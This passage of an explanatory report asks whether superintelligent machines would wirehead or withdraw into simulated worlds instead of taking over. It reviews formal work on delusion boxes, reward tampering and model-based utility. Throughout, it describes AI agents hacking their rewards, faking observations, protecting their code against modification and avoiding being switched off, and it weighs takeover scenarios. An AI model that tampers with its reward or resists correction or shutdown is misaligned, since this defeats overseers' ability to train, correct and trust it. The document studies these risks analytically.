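# Superintelligent machines that withdraw into a simulated world instead of taking over

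## What is the idea, and why would a machine do this?

One speculative idea is that a superintelligent machine, one far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task, might never try to take over the world because it could build a simulated one and stay there. For example, a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible could seize the world's factories, along with the mines and power stations that supply them, and fight anyone who resisted. Or it could run a simulation in which it already owns every factory on Earth, and leave the real ones alone.

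The paperclip machine comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which it resists every attempt to divert it and converts the Earth, then growing stretches of space, into paperclip factories. In this report, a takeover is an ending like that one, where a machine gains control of the physical world against the will of the people in it. Withdrawal is the ending with the simulation, where a machine stops pursuing its goals in the physical world and turns to a world it has built for itself. A constructed world is the simulation, which the machine runs for its own use and in which it achieves its goals or seems to. I use these terms for convenience, since the idea has no settled name. It has no founding paper either, and most statements of it are a few lines long, in works about something else.

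The behaviour can be called "solipsism" if the word means only acting as if one's own world were the only one that counts. A machine could withdraw without believing the philosophical thesis of that name, that nothing exists outside one's own mind. *Position: Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, uses "solipsistic superintelligence" differently, to mean a very capable system whose training took no account of other agents adapting to it.

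### Reward, goals and wireheading

In this literature, an agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions. Saying that it "wants" something means that its choices tend towards that thing. A reward or a utility function can steer those choices, and casual discussion often confuses the two. A reward is a number that comes from outside the machine's decision process and that its training or design drives it to increase. A utility function is a ranking of possible states of the world that the machine uses to judge its plans. To judge a plan, it also needs a world model, an internal picture of how the world is and how its actions would change it.

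A reward-driven paperclip machine tries to maximize a number that its designers hoped would track paperclips, and it can raise that number by tampering with the paperclip counter. A machine with a utility function over paperclips uses its world model to predict how many paperclips each plan leads to, and picks the plan with the most. Tampering with the counter wouldn't produce more paperclips, so this machine has no reason to do it.

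*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) puts both quantities into one small model. A principal, the person or group the machine works for, has a utility function *u*. When the world is in state *s*, the principal issues an inner reward *ř* = *u*(*s*), an honest grade for that state. The machine never receives *ř* directly, only *r* = *d*ₛ(*ř*), where *d*ₛ represents any change to the grade before it reaches the machine. If the equipment works properly, *r* equals *ř*. If the machine has jammed its reward sensor at 1, *r* is 1 however badly things are going. Because *d*ₛ is part of the state of the world, a machine that can act on the world may be able to change *d*ₛ.

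Jamming the sensor is a case of wireheading, which means getting reward by acting on the reward mechanism itself instead of doing what the reward is meant to measure. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) classes wireheading as a subset of reward hacking, the broader practice of scoring well by exploiting flaws in how a task is measured. The Next Web's history of the idea, *AIs could become reward junkies* (2021), uses the term more loosely, applying it to a game-playing program that earned points for items along a racetrack and so skidded in circles collecting them without finishing the course. Under the narrower definition, that is only reward hacking, because the program left the scoring mechanism alone.

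The word "wireheading" goes back to a 1953 experiment in which the psychologist James Olds implanted electrodes in rats' brains and let the animals switch on the current with a lever. He and Peter Milner reported in 1954 that the rats pressed it 1,920 times an hour. No rat died in the original experiments, according to The Next Web, although many retellings say they pressed until they starved. A 1971 study did seem to show self-starvation. Later neuroscientists have suggested that the current may have produced craving without enjoyment, which would make the rats a poor model for a machine that is content with what it has.

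The word "wirehead" comes from Larry Niven's science fiction. It is usually dated to his 1969 story "Death by Ecstasy", but a reader who checked the text reported in the forum thread *Origin of "Wirehead"?* that they found only "current addiction" there, and found "wirehead" in a Niven story from 1973.

Only a reward-driven machine can wirehead in the way the rats did because, as Hibbard (2013) points out in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, agents without a reward signal have nothing that corresponds exactly to the wire. Whether they have a looser equivalent depends on which version of the idea is being considered.

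### Three versions that people run together

In the simplest version, a machine sets its reward to the maximum and leaves it there. Tyler, in *The Wirehead Problem*, imagines a machine that is supposed to find prime numbers and records how many it has found in a counter. It can raise the counter without testing any numbers. *AIXIjs* (2017), a JavaScript demonstration of learning agents, includes a similar shortcut in a toy grid world. One tile lets the agent alter its sensors so that every reward reads as the largest number the software can safely hold, about 10¹⁶, which is far more than the agent could earn by following the rules. Stepping on that tile is almost by definition rational for an agent that maximises reward.

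Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s, once did something like this by accident. It could rewrite its own rules for judging what was worth doing. Lenat would leave it running overnight and often find it idle in the morning, because it had changed its rules to value making no errors as highly as making new discoveries, and then met the new standard by doing nothing. Yampolskiy retells the episode in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014) as one of the few historical examples of machine wireheading. The episode shows that a self-modifying program can end up inert, but Eurisko had no means of taking over, so we can't infer that a program would prefer inertia to conquest.

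In another version, the machine leaves the reward rule alone and feeds itself false observations. In Tyler's example, a machine whose job is to cool the planet plunges the thermometers it has access to into liquid nitrogen. It only has to make the thermometers read low, and everything else it sees can stay the same. Mathematical models represent this kind of deception with a delusion box, a device that lets an agent replace its observations with ones it chooses.

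The version closest to the paperclip case is the constructed world, a rich simulation in which the machine has achieved its goal. Yampolskiy stated the idea early and explicitly in a single sentence, writing that a machine with a task "may create a virtual world in which the task is completed" and place itself there. He classes this as sensory illusion, along with television, novels and video games. That is partly fair, but it leaves out what the machine does afterwards. A machine whose reward is stuck at its maximum has nothing further to do, whereas a machine in a constructed world can go on planning and acting on simulated objects, running factories and perhaps outwitting rivals. Such a world also takes far more resources to produce than overwriting one number.

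A machine in a constructed world may or may not know where it is. A deceived machine takes the simulation for reality and believes that it has won. Since it built the simulation, it must once have known the truth and then lost or overwritten that knowledge. An undeceived machine knows that its world is simulated and does not mind. It doesn't need to deceive itself, but it does need goals that a simulation can satisfy. In Robert Nozick's experience machine thought experiment, a person faces a similar choice about whether to plug into a pleasant simulated life. Discussions of withdrawal often confuse these two cases, but a proof that no machine could deceive itself would not rule out the undeceived one.

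### From a joke to four premises

The best-known argument for expecting this is a joking tweet by the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach, which says that a superintelligent machine will never "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function". Bach posted it by April 2018, the date of a copy by Handelman (2018), in *Joscha Bach, Ph.D., ‘The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence’*. The theorem is named after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*. The blog post *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* describes the tweet as tongue-in-cheek and interprets it as a reply to Bostrom. In that reading, the paperclip machine would foresee how much work it takes to turn the universe into paperclips, and would alter itself to stop caring.

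Stanisław Lem described earlier versions of the idea. In his novel *The Futurological Congress* (1971), which the same blog post quotes, a fictional textbook teaches that a dim machine does what people tell it, while a clever one first works out whether it would be easier to do the task or to get out of it. In 1964 Lem had already suggested a similar withdrawal by whole technological civilisations, which might cut themselves off from reality and end up "encysted" in virtual pleasures, as The Next Web recounts. He and others offered this as a reason why astronomers see no sign of aliens. Withdrawal into a constructed world also combines two outcomes that Gizmodo's *7 Totally Unexpected Outcomes That Could Follow the Singularity* lists separately, wireheading machines and a machine that moves into an extremely small and dense region of space and ignores humanity from there.

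Bach's line is a theorem in name only. It has no definitions and no proof, and the words "bother" and "harder" presuppose a machine that economises on effort. Some machines might. But a machine that ranks outcomes by the number of paperclips has no reason to prefer an easy result to a large one, and people routinely take on goals far harder than getting hold of a drug. Even at face value the line covers only the hacked reward. To get from there to a machine that leaves the physical world alone, a defender of withdrawal has to establish four things:

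1. The machine can produce what it wants inside itself.
2. Producing it there costs less, and is surer to succeed, than conquest.
3. The machine can accept the result as what it wanted.
4. Once it has the result, it needs nothing more from outside.

A machine that wants a number can produce it internally almost trivially, but the dispute is over whether a machine that wants paperclips can also get what it wants internally. One commenter in the forum thread *Wait But Why—The AI Revolution Part 2* argued that it can, because the real goal of any machine is the output of whatever component decides that the goal has been reached. A robot built to shoot blue things would then ultimately aim to perceive that it is shooting blue things. If that were right, every machine would want something internal. But a machine can use a detector to find out whether there are paperclips without ranking possible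 futures by the detector's reading, much as a person can check a bank balance without caring about the screen. A reader commenting on *the shape of heaven*, a short story about machines that withdraw, also offered people as a counterexample, since many would turn down a perfect simulation because they care about suffering outside it.

The argument that withdrawal is easier than conquest is strongest when the machine hacks its own reward. Editing a memory location, or talking a technician into doing it, is quick and quiet, whereas conquest is slow and a failed attempt could get the machine switched off. If the machine builds a simulated world instead, the comparison depends on how much computing the simulation needs. In either case, ease matters only if the machine has to choose between withdrawal and conquest. A machine that could tamper with its reward today and seize the factories next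 year would need some further reason not to seize them.

To accept the simulation, a deceived machine has to form a false belief and keep it. An undeceived machine accepts the simulation easily if its goals allow it to, and otherwise has no motive to build one. In both cases, the machine decides before it enters, using the goals it has then. Gizmodo notes that the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro expects machines to work hard to avoid wireheading for this reason, since it would damage their goals.

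The idea tends to rest on an unstated claim that the machine then needs nothing from outside. Tyler points out that heroin addicts have short-circuited their reward systems but still need money, which some of them get through crime. A simulated world likewise runs on physical computers, which need power and which somebody can unplug. *the shape of heaven*, which its author labels "just for fun", is unusually explicit about this dependence. Its machines become addicted to the simulations they create, and humanity celebrates having escaped the paperclip maximiser. But before the machines withdraw, they have panicked governments build data centres for them, and their parting message threatens to invade the human world if anyone invades theirs.

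### The attractor argument

Forum debate in 2026 produced a more ambitious form of the idea, the attractor argument, in which wireheading is a way to contain a dangerous machine. An attractor is a state that a system moves towards from many different starting points. According to the argument, any sufficiently capable machine that reflects on itself will notice that an internal simulation delivers utility faster and more reliably than the outside world, which is slow, noisy and subject to physical limits. If the machine can also collapse all future utility into the present, a step called temporal decoupling, the simulation becomes infinitely preferable. The machine would reason its way into the simulation without anyone setting a trap, which is supposed to be an advantage because a machine that recognised a trap might find a way round it.

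The argument's weak point is its early use of the phrase "delivers utility". A mechanism can deliver reward, and a simulation might do so quickly, but a utility function only ranks states of the world. If it ranks them by the number of real paperclips, a simulation full of imaginary ones ranks near the bottom however fast it runs. The argument works only if the machine is driven by reward or has goals that a simulation can meet, and self-reflection does not make either true.

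Temporal decoupling is also meant to make the machine harmless. A machine with no representation of "next" could not carry out a multi-step plan or protect a future self it could not conceive of. Observers could also check that it had withdrawn, because it would stop responding to inputs that arrive in sequence. Faking this while still plotting would require the sequential thought it had lost.

The argument's proponent concedes that this corresponds to nothing in present hardware, which keeps time in a clock register. Corrupting the clock crashes the machine. Making the machine value the future less leaves it running step by step as before, so it never goes silent as the argument predicts. Stretching its sense of time, so that one tick of the clock counts as a thousand years, gives it more reason to protect each coming tick. The remaining possibility is a machine stuck in a loop of very high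 reward. It might look as quiet from outside as the argument requires, but it would still have a future and a strong reason to stop anyone from cutting the loop short.

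## Would a machine that seeks reward choose false observations?

The strongest formal support for withdrawal comes from Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They argued that three of four kinds of ideally intelligent agent would rewrite their observations before receiving them if they could. They call most of their results "statements" backed by "arguments", and give proofs only where they can. Hibbard comments in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) that the arguments look formal but aren't complete proofs.

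### How the delusion box works

Ring and Orseau's agents are variations on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a learning agent. At each step the agent chooses an action and receives an observation. It remembers all its past actions and observations, and considers every computer program that would have produced those observations in response to those actions. Each program is a candidate for what the world might be, and AIXI gives shorter programs more weight. To choose an action, the agent works through the futures that might follow, scores every step of each one, weights each score by how likely and how distant that step is, and takes the action with the highest total. No real computer could do this calculation, but Ring and Orseau use agents of this kind because only they are guaranteed to find the best strategy, which makes them useful for studying the limits of real agents.

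The utility function scores the agent's history rather than states of the world, and that history contains only what the agent has observed and done.

In the usual version of this model, the environment sends its observations straight to the agent. Ring and Orseau put a box in between. They call everything in the world apart from the box the inner environment, and each step then runs as follows:

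1. The agent issues an action with two parts, an ordinary action *a* and a program *d*.
2. The inner environment responds to *a* with an observation *o*.
3. The box runs *d* on *o*.
4. The agent receives the result, *d*(*o*), in place of *o*.

At first, *d* passes every observation through unchanged. The agent has to discover by trial and error that its actions have two parts. It can then make a thermometer that reads 30 degrees appear to read 15, or replace everything it sees. The box stands for any way an agent could alter its inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward. The sensor-altering tile in *AIXIjs* is a very simple delusion box.

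According to the reference entry *Delusion Box*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had already made a similar argument about AIXI. He expected AIXI to find ways to control its reward channel, so its users couldn't use rewards to train it to do what they wanted.

### The reward-seeker's choice

Each observation that Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent receives includes a reward between 0 and 1 alongside other information about the world. The agent adds up the rewards over a fixed number of coming steps, weighting each step equally. If it is certain that the box exists, it writes a program that replaces the reward with 1.

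It may not be certain. Let *P* be the probability that the agent assigns to the box's existence, and let *r* be the average reward per step that it expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Ring and Orseau compare a pessimistic estimate of using the box with an optimistic estimate of leaving it alone:

- Using the box is worth at least *P*. If the box exists, the agent gets a reward of 1. If it doesn't, assume that the attempt earns nothing.
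- Leaving it alone is worth at most *rP* + (1 − *P*). If the box exists, the agent earns *r*. If it doesn't, assume that the world pays the maximum of 1.

The box therefore wins once *P* is greater than *rP* + (1 − *P*), which rearranges to *P* > 1/(2 − *r*).

For an agent that averages 0.6 without the box, the threshold is 1/1.4, or about 0.71. If it is 80% sure that the box exists, using it is worth at least 0.8 and leaving it alone is worth at most 0.68. For an agent that averages 0.9 without the box, the threshold rises to about 0.91. At 80% confidence, these bounds are 0.8 and 0.92, so they no longer show that using the box is better.

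The threshold is the latest point at which the agent will switch, but it may switch much sooner. Suppose the agent still earns *r* when it tries to use a box that isn't there. Trying the box then has an expected reward of *P* + (1 − *P*)*r*, which is more than *r* whenever *P* is above zero and *r* is below 1. Under that assumption, even an agent averaging 0.9 should try the box if there is a 1% chance that it exists.

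Exploration raises *P* by eliminating rival explanations. The agent initially considers many kinds of world possible, and a world with a box is only one of them. Whenever an action changes what the agent sees in the way a box would, the agent can discard the worlds in which it would have seen something else, so worlds with a box make up a larger share of those that remain. Hibbard writes that the agent can push *P* arbitrarily close to 1 this way.

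But Ring and Orseau only assume, in a footnote, that the agent has already explored this much and that *P* is as high as the argument needs. An agent that maximises reward can settle into a routine that yields adequate reward and never try the actions that would reveal the box. So their result is better read as describing what a reward-seeker does once it knows that it can tamper.

The later model in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* also suggests why tampering might appear only in more capable machines. In its example, a chess-playing agent gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Say the agent wins 70% of its games and loses the rest, for an average of 0.4. If it has an even chance of locking its reward sensor at 1, and loses the game when it fails, tampering is worth 0 on average, so it should keep playing chess. If it improves enough to succeed 95% of the time, tampering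 is worth 0.9. The reward scheme is the same in both cases, and the agent may have behaved well under it until it got better at tampering.

### Seeking goals, predictions or knowledge

Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent scores 1 when it reaches its goal, which it can do only once, and 0 at every other step. It judges whether it has succeeded from its observations alone. Each step of delay halves the value of success.

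Suppose that reaching the goal honestly takes ten steps, while the box can display a convincing success in three. Honest success is worth 2⁻¹⁰ and faking it is worth at least *P* × 2⁻³, so the agent prefers faking once *P* exceeds 2⁻⁷, or 1 in 128. This argument applies only when the box is faster, because if honest success also took three steps, the threshold for *P* would be 1.

The prediction-seeking agent scores 1 every time it correctly predicts its next observation. It makes many errors when predicting a complicated world, but none when predicting a box that produces the same observation forever. The agent also learns that some box exists before it learns how the rest of the world works, because it makes fewer mistakes in learning the vaguer claim. Ring and Orseau expect the agent to switch to the box as soon as it assigns more than half of the remaining probability to worlds with a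 box.

The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace their real observations, which blinds them to the outside world. The reward-seeker changes only its reward and still sees everything else. Ring and Orseau compare it to a drug user who can still reason and take in information. The agent with the simplest motive for using the box therefore doesn't withdraw into a simulated world. It stays in the real one, with an accurate view of its surroundings and a reward fixed at 1. The other two agents do cut themselves off, but neither needs a rich simulation. The goal-seeker needs only a short run of observations that counts as success, and the prediction-seeker does best with monotonous observations.

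The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many candidate worlds as it can by a fixed future time, so it looks for observations that it can't predict. If it writes the box's program itself, it learns nothing new about the world from the output, except at most that it lives in one of the many worlds that contain a box. To find out which one, it needs real observations, which the box would block. Ring and Orseau conclude that an ideal agent of this kind, one that already knows its environment and plans accordingly, will not consistently use the box. They expect a learning version to behave similarly.

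In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) adds that the argument works provided the box can't run programs that produce every observation at random with equal probability. If it could, the agent would have an endless supply of unpredictable observations and might choose those over the world.

Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeker may be the best design for artificial general intelligence, because it behaves as its designers intended. Hibbard is less keen, since such an agent could still take harmful actions to reach its goal. The knowledge-seeker is the only one of the agents that resists the box, but it never stops wanting to learn everything about its environment, which gives it good reason to take control of that environment.

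### An agent that can be destroyed

In the first half of the paper, nothing can happen to the agents, so they lose nothing by ignoring the world. In the second half, Ring and Orseau make them mortal. The inner environment now contains the agent's code and can read and overwrite it. Each action also has a new third part, the next version of the agent's code.

They then introduce a survival agent, which scores 1 on each step if its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. This agent normally avoids the box, because false observations would hide threats to its code. It uses the box only in unusual environments that would modify its code if it refused.

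An agent that wants to survive can also become too cautious to learn. In Ring and Orseau's example, one action causes the environment to delete the agent for one step and then restore it. Once the agent considers this likely enough, it never tries that action again. If the action later became harmless, or even useful, the agent would not find out. Ring and Orseau reach this conclusion with a technique that Orseau had earlier applied to AIXI. This is one reason to doubt that a reward-seeker will always explore far enough to find a box.

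The main result about mortality in "Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" concerns a reward-seeker with a delusion box, which lets it fake its own observations. The paper works out a special case in which only two programs can ever run, the agent itself and a "simpleton" that repeats the same action forever and makes the box output zeros. It also assumes that the agent still receives accurate information about the world alongside its faked reward. The agent can keep its reward at 1 while its code is intact, but the reward drops to 0 if the simpleton replaces it. The agent therefore gets full reward exactly when its code survives, which is also how the survival agent is scored. Two ideal agents with the same scores and time horizon behave identically, so the reward-seeker becomes a survival agent.

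The proof covers only this special case, but Ring and Orseau think the lesson is more general. If so, there is less reason to expect a machine to become passive once it controls its reward. After the reward-seeker has fixed its reward, only staying intact can still affect its score, and it still observes the world accurately enough to notice danger.

The agents that blind themselves face a harder problem. The goal-seeker might make itself safe before it uses the box, and Ring and Orseau mention hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating as ways to do this. The prediction-seeker needs information about dangers to live longer, but new information brings the prediction errors it wants to avoid. The knowledge-seeker also has to protect its code, but it doesn't become a pure survival agent, because merely staying alive doesn't teach it anything.

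### What the model takes for granted

Ring and Orseau give their agents unlimited computing power and a perfect memory, so an agent never overlooks a way to tamper or misjudges whether it will work. A real machine could make either mistake. Even the mortal agents run on an infinitely fast device outside the environment. The environment can overwrite their code, but it can't cut off their electricity or leave them short of processors.

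Ring and Orseau also give the agent the box from the first step. The box runs any program instantly and keeps that program secret from the inner environment, so nobody can catch the agent using it. A real machine would have to find or build something equivalent without being stopped. Neither the reward-seeker's threshold nor the goal-seeker's accounts for the effort and risk of doing so.

The same researchers later relaxed some of these assumptions. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) defines a measure of intelligence for agents that are computed by their environment, which also limits their time and memory. A companion paper, *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012), treats memory as a part of the environment that outside events can alter, and shows that in some environments an agent can then act optimally only by behaving randomly.

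A more realistic agent would still face the same choice if it scored itself on its observations. The reward-seeker scores a number that it observes, and Ring and Orseau define the goal-seeker's goal as achieved when its observations look right. An agent that cares only about its observations and can control them will naturally do so. We can infer little from this about a machine that judges its plans by their effects on the world. Hibbard constructs examples of agents that leave the box alone because they compute utility from a learned model of their environment.

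### A maximiser has no taste for ease

Joscha Bach's joke about reward hacking, the "Lebowski theorem", resembles this result but relies on laziness. Ring and Orseau's agents choose the action with the highest expected total, regardless of effort. They would take a plan that required years of hard work if it raised that total from 0.999 to 0.9991.

*The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* quotes a passage from a Stanisław Lem novel in which some lazy computers pretend to be stupid so that people will leave them in peace. These machines value peace for its own sake, an additional goal that a reward-seeking machine doesn't automatically have.

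The forum post *The Lebowski Theorem* gives a version of the argument that doesn't assume the machine is lazy. Its example is a machine whose job is to maximise the number of smiles its cameras record. The machine could convert the solar system into tiny smiling faces, or it could feed the cameras false pictures, which would be faster and less risky. Speed and risk matter to a maximiser when they affect its score.

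How much delay matters depends on the machine's discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much it values reward one step later compared with reward now. Suppose conquest would deliver full reward 500 steps later than tampering. With a discount factor of 0.99, that later reward is worth less than 1% of the same reward now, so the machine has a strong reason to tamper. With a discount factor of 0.9999, it is worth about 95%, and the delay hardly matters. Risk also matters. If tampering succeeds 99 times in 100 and conquest 60 times in 100, and both lead to the same reward for the same length of time, tampering is the better plan. Effort can matter too, if a plan uses energy or computing time that would have earned more reward elsewhere.

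However, a commenter on the post predicted that people would switch off a machine within a few days if it openly hacked its reward. Suppose that the machine gets the full reward of 1 a day for three days before it is switched off, and that honest work would get it 0.6 a day. The hack yields 3 in total, while honest work yields 3 in five days and 219 in a year. A machine that looks more than five days ahead should therefore prefer honest work to a hack that gets it switched off. It should prefer a hack that it can keep going to either of these. The commenter described such a hack, in which the machine builds a second AI to keep its reward at the maximum until the sun burns out.

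Designers could try to make a machine lazy, for instance by lowering its score for every unit of effort. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, from If Anyone Builds It, the online supplement to a book on the dangers of superintelligence, gives a reason to doubt that this would last. A person who hates work might still build a tireless servant to do all of it. A machine that counts only its own effort could do the same, and the servant need not be lazy. A related If Anyone Builds It page, *Can we just make it lazy?*, extends this to satisficing machines, which stop once a result is good enough. Such a machine would have no objection to building a successor that doesn't stop there, or to removing its own laziness.

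The servant argument identifies a real gap in a simple effort penalty. Designers could try to close it by also counting the servant's effort, but they would then have to specify which of the machine's effects on the world count as work done on its behalf. The supplement claims more broadly that training would produce only a superficial laziness, which would disappear as the machine became more capable. This is a prediction, and the supplement reports no experiment that tests it.

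The Lebowski argument is narrower but sound if we drop the assumption that the machine is lazy. A machine that maximises the reward it receives will tamper with that reward if tampering yields reward sooner or more reliably than the alternatives and lasts long enough. Such a machine has no use for paperclips, so it has no reason to conquer anything to make them.

A machine that chooses false observations isn't necessarily passive. Once Ring and Orseau's immortal reward-seeker is certain that the box exists and has fixed its reward at 1, every ordinary action leads to the same total, so it has no preference between sitting still and dismantling a city. In their model, the agent breaks a tie by taking whichever action comes first in a fixed list, and inaction need not be first.

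## Would a machine with goals about the real world settle for a simulated one?

Ring and Orseau's agents chose false observations because they scored themselves on what they observed. A machine that scores states of the world doesn't have that reason to choose them. The standard objection to the idea that machines would withdraw is that such a machine would count achieving its goals only in a simulation as a failure.

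Suppose a machine whose goal is to make paperclips is comparing two plans. It could buy a steelworks and turn the output into paperclips, or it could build a data centre and run a simulated world there. It predicts that the steelworks would lead to billions of paperclips. The simulation would lead to almost none, although the machine would believe there were trillions. That belief doesn't improve the plan's score, because the machine scores plans by how many real paperclips they produce. It might be perfectly satisfied once inside the simulation, but it makes the choice beforehand, when it knows that the paperclips won't exist.

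Arbital's *You can't get more paperclips that way*, an entry in an online reference on AI alignment, generalises the point to any reassuring plan that people propose on the machine's behalf. If a nice plan yields some paperclips, there will generally be a nastier one that yields more, and the machine will keep looking until it finds it. Trading with humans would produce some paperclips, but taking the humans apart and using their atoms for purpose-built paperclip makers would produce more. The entry suggests imagining, instead of a mind, a time machine that emits whatever signals lead to the most paperclips. Nobody would expect such a device to emit the blueprint for a simulation. Simulation is a worse plan than trade, even for a machine too weak to seize a steelworks, because it makes no real paperclips and the data centre uses up metal and power.

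Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced systems of any design will have certain tendencies unless designers counteract them. One is that almost all systems will protect their utility functions and the equipment that measures their utility. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk on the paper, illustrated this with a chess robot that keeps its number of wins in an internal register. If the robot's goal is a large number in that register, it can cheat just as Tyler's prime-counting machine could. If its utility function describes what should happen in the world, the problem goes away.

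Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a similar argument with a pill. He wrote in about 2006 that he would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that people not die. He would be happy with whatever he did after taking the pill, but that gives him no reason to take it now. A machine that can rewrite its own goals is in the same position, because any motive for rewriting them has to come from the goals it already has.

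Omohundro lists three exceptions. A machine might have a peculiar goal that refers to its own stored utility function, such as maximising the time for which that function is zero. It might delete parts of a very large utility function to save storage, if it expected never to need them. Or it might add a desire for revenge, even at some disadvantage to itself, and show this to its rivals as a deterrent. A commenter on a forum post by erratio adds a fourth, in which a gifted painter who cares only about music and a gifted composer who cares only about painting would both gain by swapping goals. None of these gives a paperclip machine a reason to enter a simulation, and the desire for revenge would make it more dangerous to the people around it.

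All of this is argument rather than experiment. *AI prediction case study 5*, part of a series assessing predictions about AI, classifies Omohundro's case as resting on philosophical argument and expert judgement.

### Computing utility from a model

Hibbard turned the objection into a design he calls a model-based utility function. The agent first infers a model of its environment from everything it has done and observed. It then computes utility from the state of that model, so observations affect utility only as evidence of what the world is like.

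Hibbard uses his dogs to explain the difference. He can't see or hear them as he writes, but he is reasonably satisfied because he believes they are resting in the kitchen. If he watches a film, he will use its scenes to update his picture of a make-believe world and leave his picture of the real one alone. An agent built this way would treat a simulated world as he treats the film.

One of his two worked examples has an environment with a single visible variable, either true or false, that takes a new random value every four steps. The agent scores 1 each time it guesses the next value correctly. If it watches the variable, it guesses right on three steps in four and half the time on the other, for an average of 0.875. It also has a small delusion box, which it could use to make every guess look correct. But its utility depends on the variable in its model of the world, and using the box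 would leave it guessing blindly at that variable and lower its average to 0.5, so it leaves its observations alone.

The same reasoning applies whenever the world is partly unpredictable, because the agent needs new observations to keep its estimates accurate. In a fully predictable world, an agent with a perfect model would no longer need its sensors and might not care what they showed, but it would still have no reason to stop acting on the world.

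A machine with a goal about paperclips could still settle for a simulation if it scores plans by how many paperclips it will later believe there are, rather than how many there will be. The two scores are the same until the machine can tamper with its beliefs. Brian Tomasik describes "belief-based" rewards with the example of an animal that feels relief when it believes it is safe from predators, even if its raw sensations haven't changed. An animal trying to be safe will check the bushes, but a false belief would work just as well for one trying to feel relief. Tomasik has in mind agents that try to improve the external world, and the standard objection covers only those agents.

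Hibbard also asks whether an agent that resists delusion might later replace its utility function with one that favors delusion. He proves that it won't, provided that its discount factor is constant, the environment can't read or alter its program, and it changes itself only for a strict improvement. The agent judges every proposed change by its current utility function, so changing its goals never scores higher than keeping them. The proof doesn't require utility to be model-based, so an agent that seeks reward would also keep seeking it. A machine therefore tends to keep whichever kind of goal it started with.

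It also requires a machine that can foresee changes to itself. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, distinguish two ways for an agent to forecast the results of its current policy. One allows for later events that modify the policy, while the other assumes that the agent will follow the same policy forever. An agent that plans with the second kind of forecast could unintentionally take an action that corrupts its goals, because its forecasts never include such a change.

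The biggest limitation of Hibbard's design is that designers must specify the goal before the agent has learned its model. His example is a utility function that equals 1 when John Smith is healthy. The agent must find matches for "John Smith" and for his health in its learned model. If it finds none, it fails or keeps searching. Hibbard expects designers to manage this for agents in the physical world, but he supports the approach with two toy examples and does not prove that it works for any broad class of agents.

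### A theorem and its counterexample

Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter put the core of Hibbard's argument into a short theorem in an appendix to *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. They split each state of the world *s* into two parts. One is the delusion *d*ₛ, which records how the machine has altered its reward. The other is the inner state *š*, which is everything else, including the chessboard if the machine plays chess. Suppose that the utility function depends only on *š*. The expected utility of an action *a* is then

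*V*(*a*) = Σ *B*(*š* | *a*) *u*(*š*),

where the sum runs over all inner states and *B*(*š* | *a*) is the probability that the machine assigns to *š* if it takes action *a*. The delusion has dropped out. Two actions that lead to the same chess positions get the same score, whether or not one of them also jams the reward sensor, so the machine has no incentive to jam it.

Their counterexample is a machine with the utility function *u*(*s*) = *d*ₛ(*u*′(*s*)), where *u*′ is the state's grade before tampering. This is a legitimate ranking of states of the world, since *d*ₛ is part of the state. It ranks states by their grade after tampering, so its highest value comes in states where the tampering turns every grade into a 1. A machine with this utility function could have an accurate model of the world, know what it was doing, and still jam the sensor.

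A machine with goals about the real world may still settle for a simulated one unless those goals don't depend on the machinery that reports on the world. The theorem nearly assumes its conclusion, since a machine that doesn't care about delusion obviously won't seek it, but together with the counterexample it shows which condition matters. Designers would find that condition hard to check in a neural network because they may not be able to tell which part of the machine's internal state represents the delusion.

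Everitt and Hutter show that if tampering can change the utility of any state by at most ε, the value of every action stays within ε of its undeluded value. Delusion can therefore change the machine's choice only between actions whose undeluded values are within 2ε of each other. On a scale from 0 to 1 with ε at 0.01, the machine would give up at most 0.02 of undeluded value for a delusion.

A machine that has to learn its goal can go wrong in another way. In the paper's example, a chess machine thinks it two-thirds likely that losing is bad (−1) and one-third likely that losing is good (+1). It can reach a neutral position, worth 0 either way, or it can lose. If its sensors are accurate, losing is worth −1/3, so it should stay neutral. But if it loses on purpose and jams its reward sensor at 1, it will see a reward that fits only the hypothesis that losing is good. It therefore expects to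 become certain that it has done well, and values the plan at 1. The machine would be faking evidence about what its task is, rather than success at the task. This is a more promising route to withdrawal than the paperclip case, because a machine still uncertain about its purpose might arrange to receive evidence that its purpose is something a simulation could supply.

Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to allow only actions for which the rewards the machine expects to see match those predicted by its beliefs about the goal. The machine can still revise those beliefs when a reward surprises it, but it can't plan to shift them in a direction it chooses. They tested this in a toy world with 20 states and 10 candidate utility functions. An ordinary reward-seeker always chose a state with a jammed sensor. Under most settings, the restricted machine could choose only states with accurate sensors.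 The result covers a machine that acts once and receives one reward, and they leave longer sequences of actions for later work.

### Would this make alignment easy?

One reply open to a defender of the Lebowski argument is that the standard objection assumes machines have human scruples. If designers reward a chess machine according to a number in a register, the machine may understand that incrementing the register isn't winning at chess, but that understanding gives it no reason to care.

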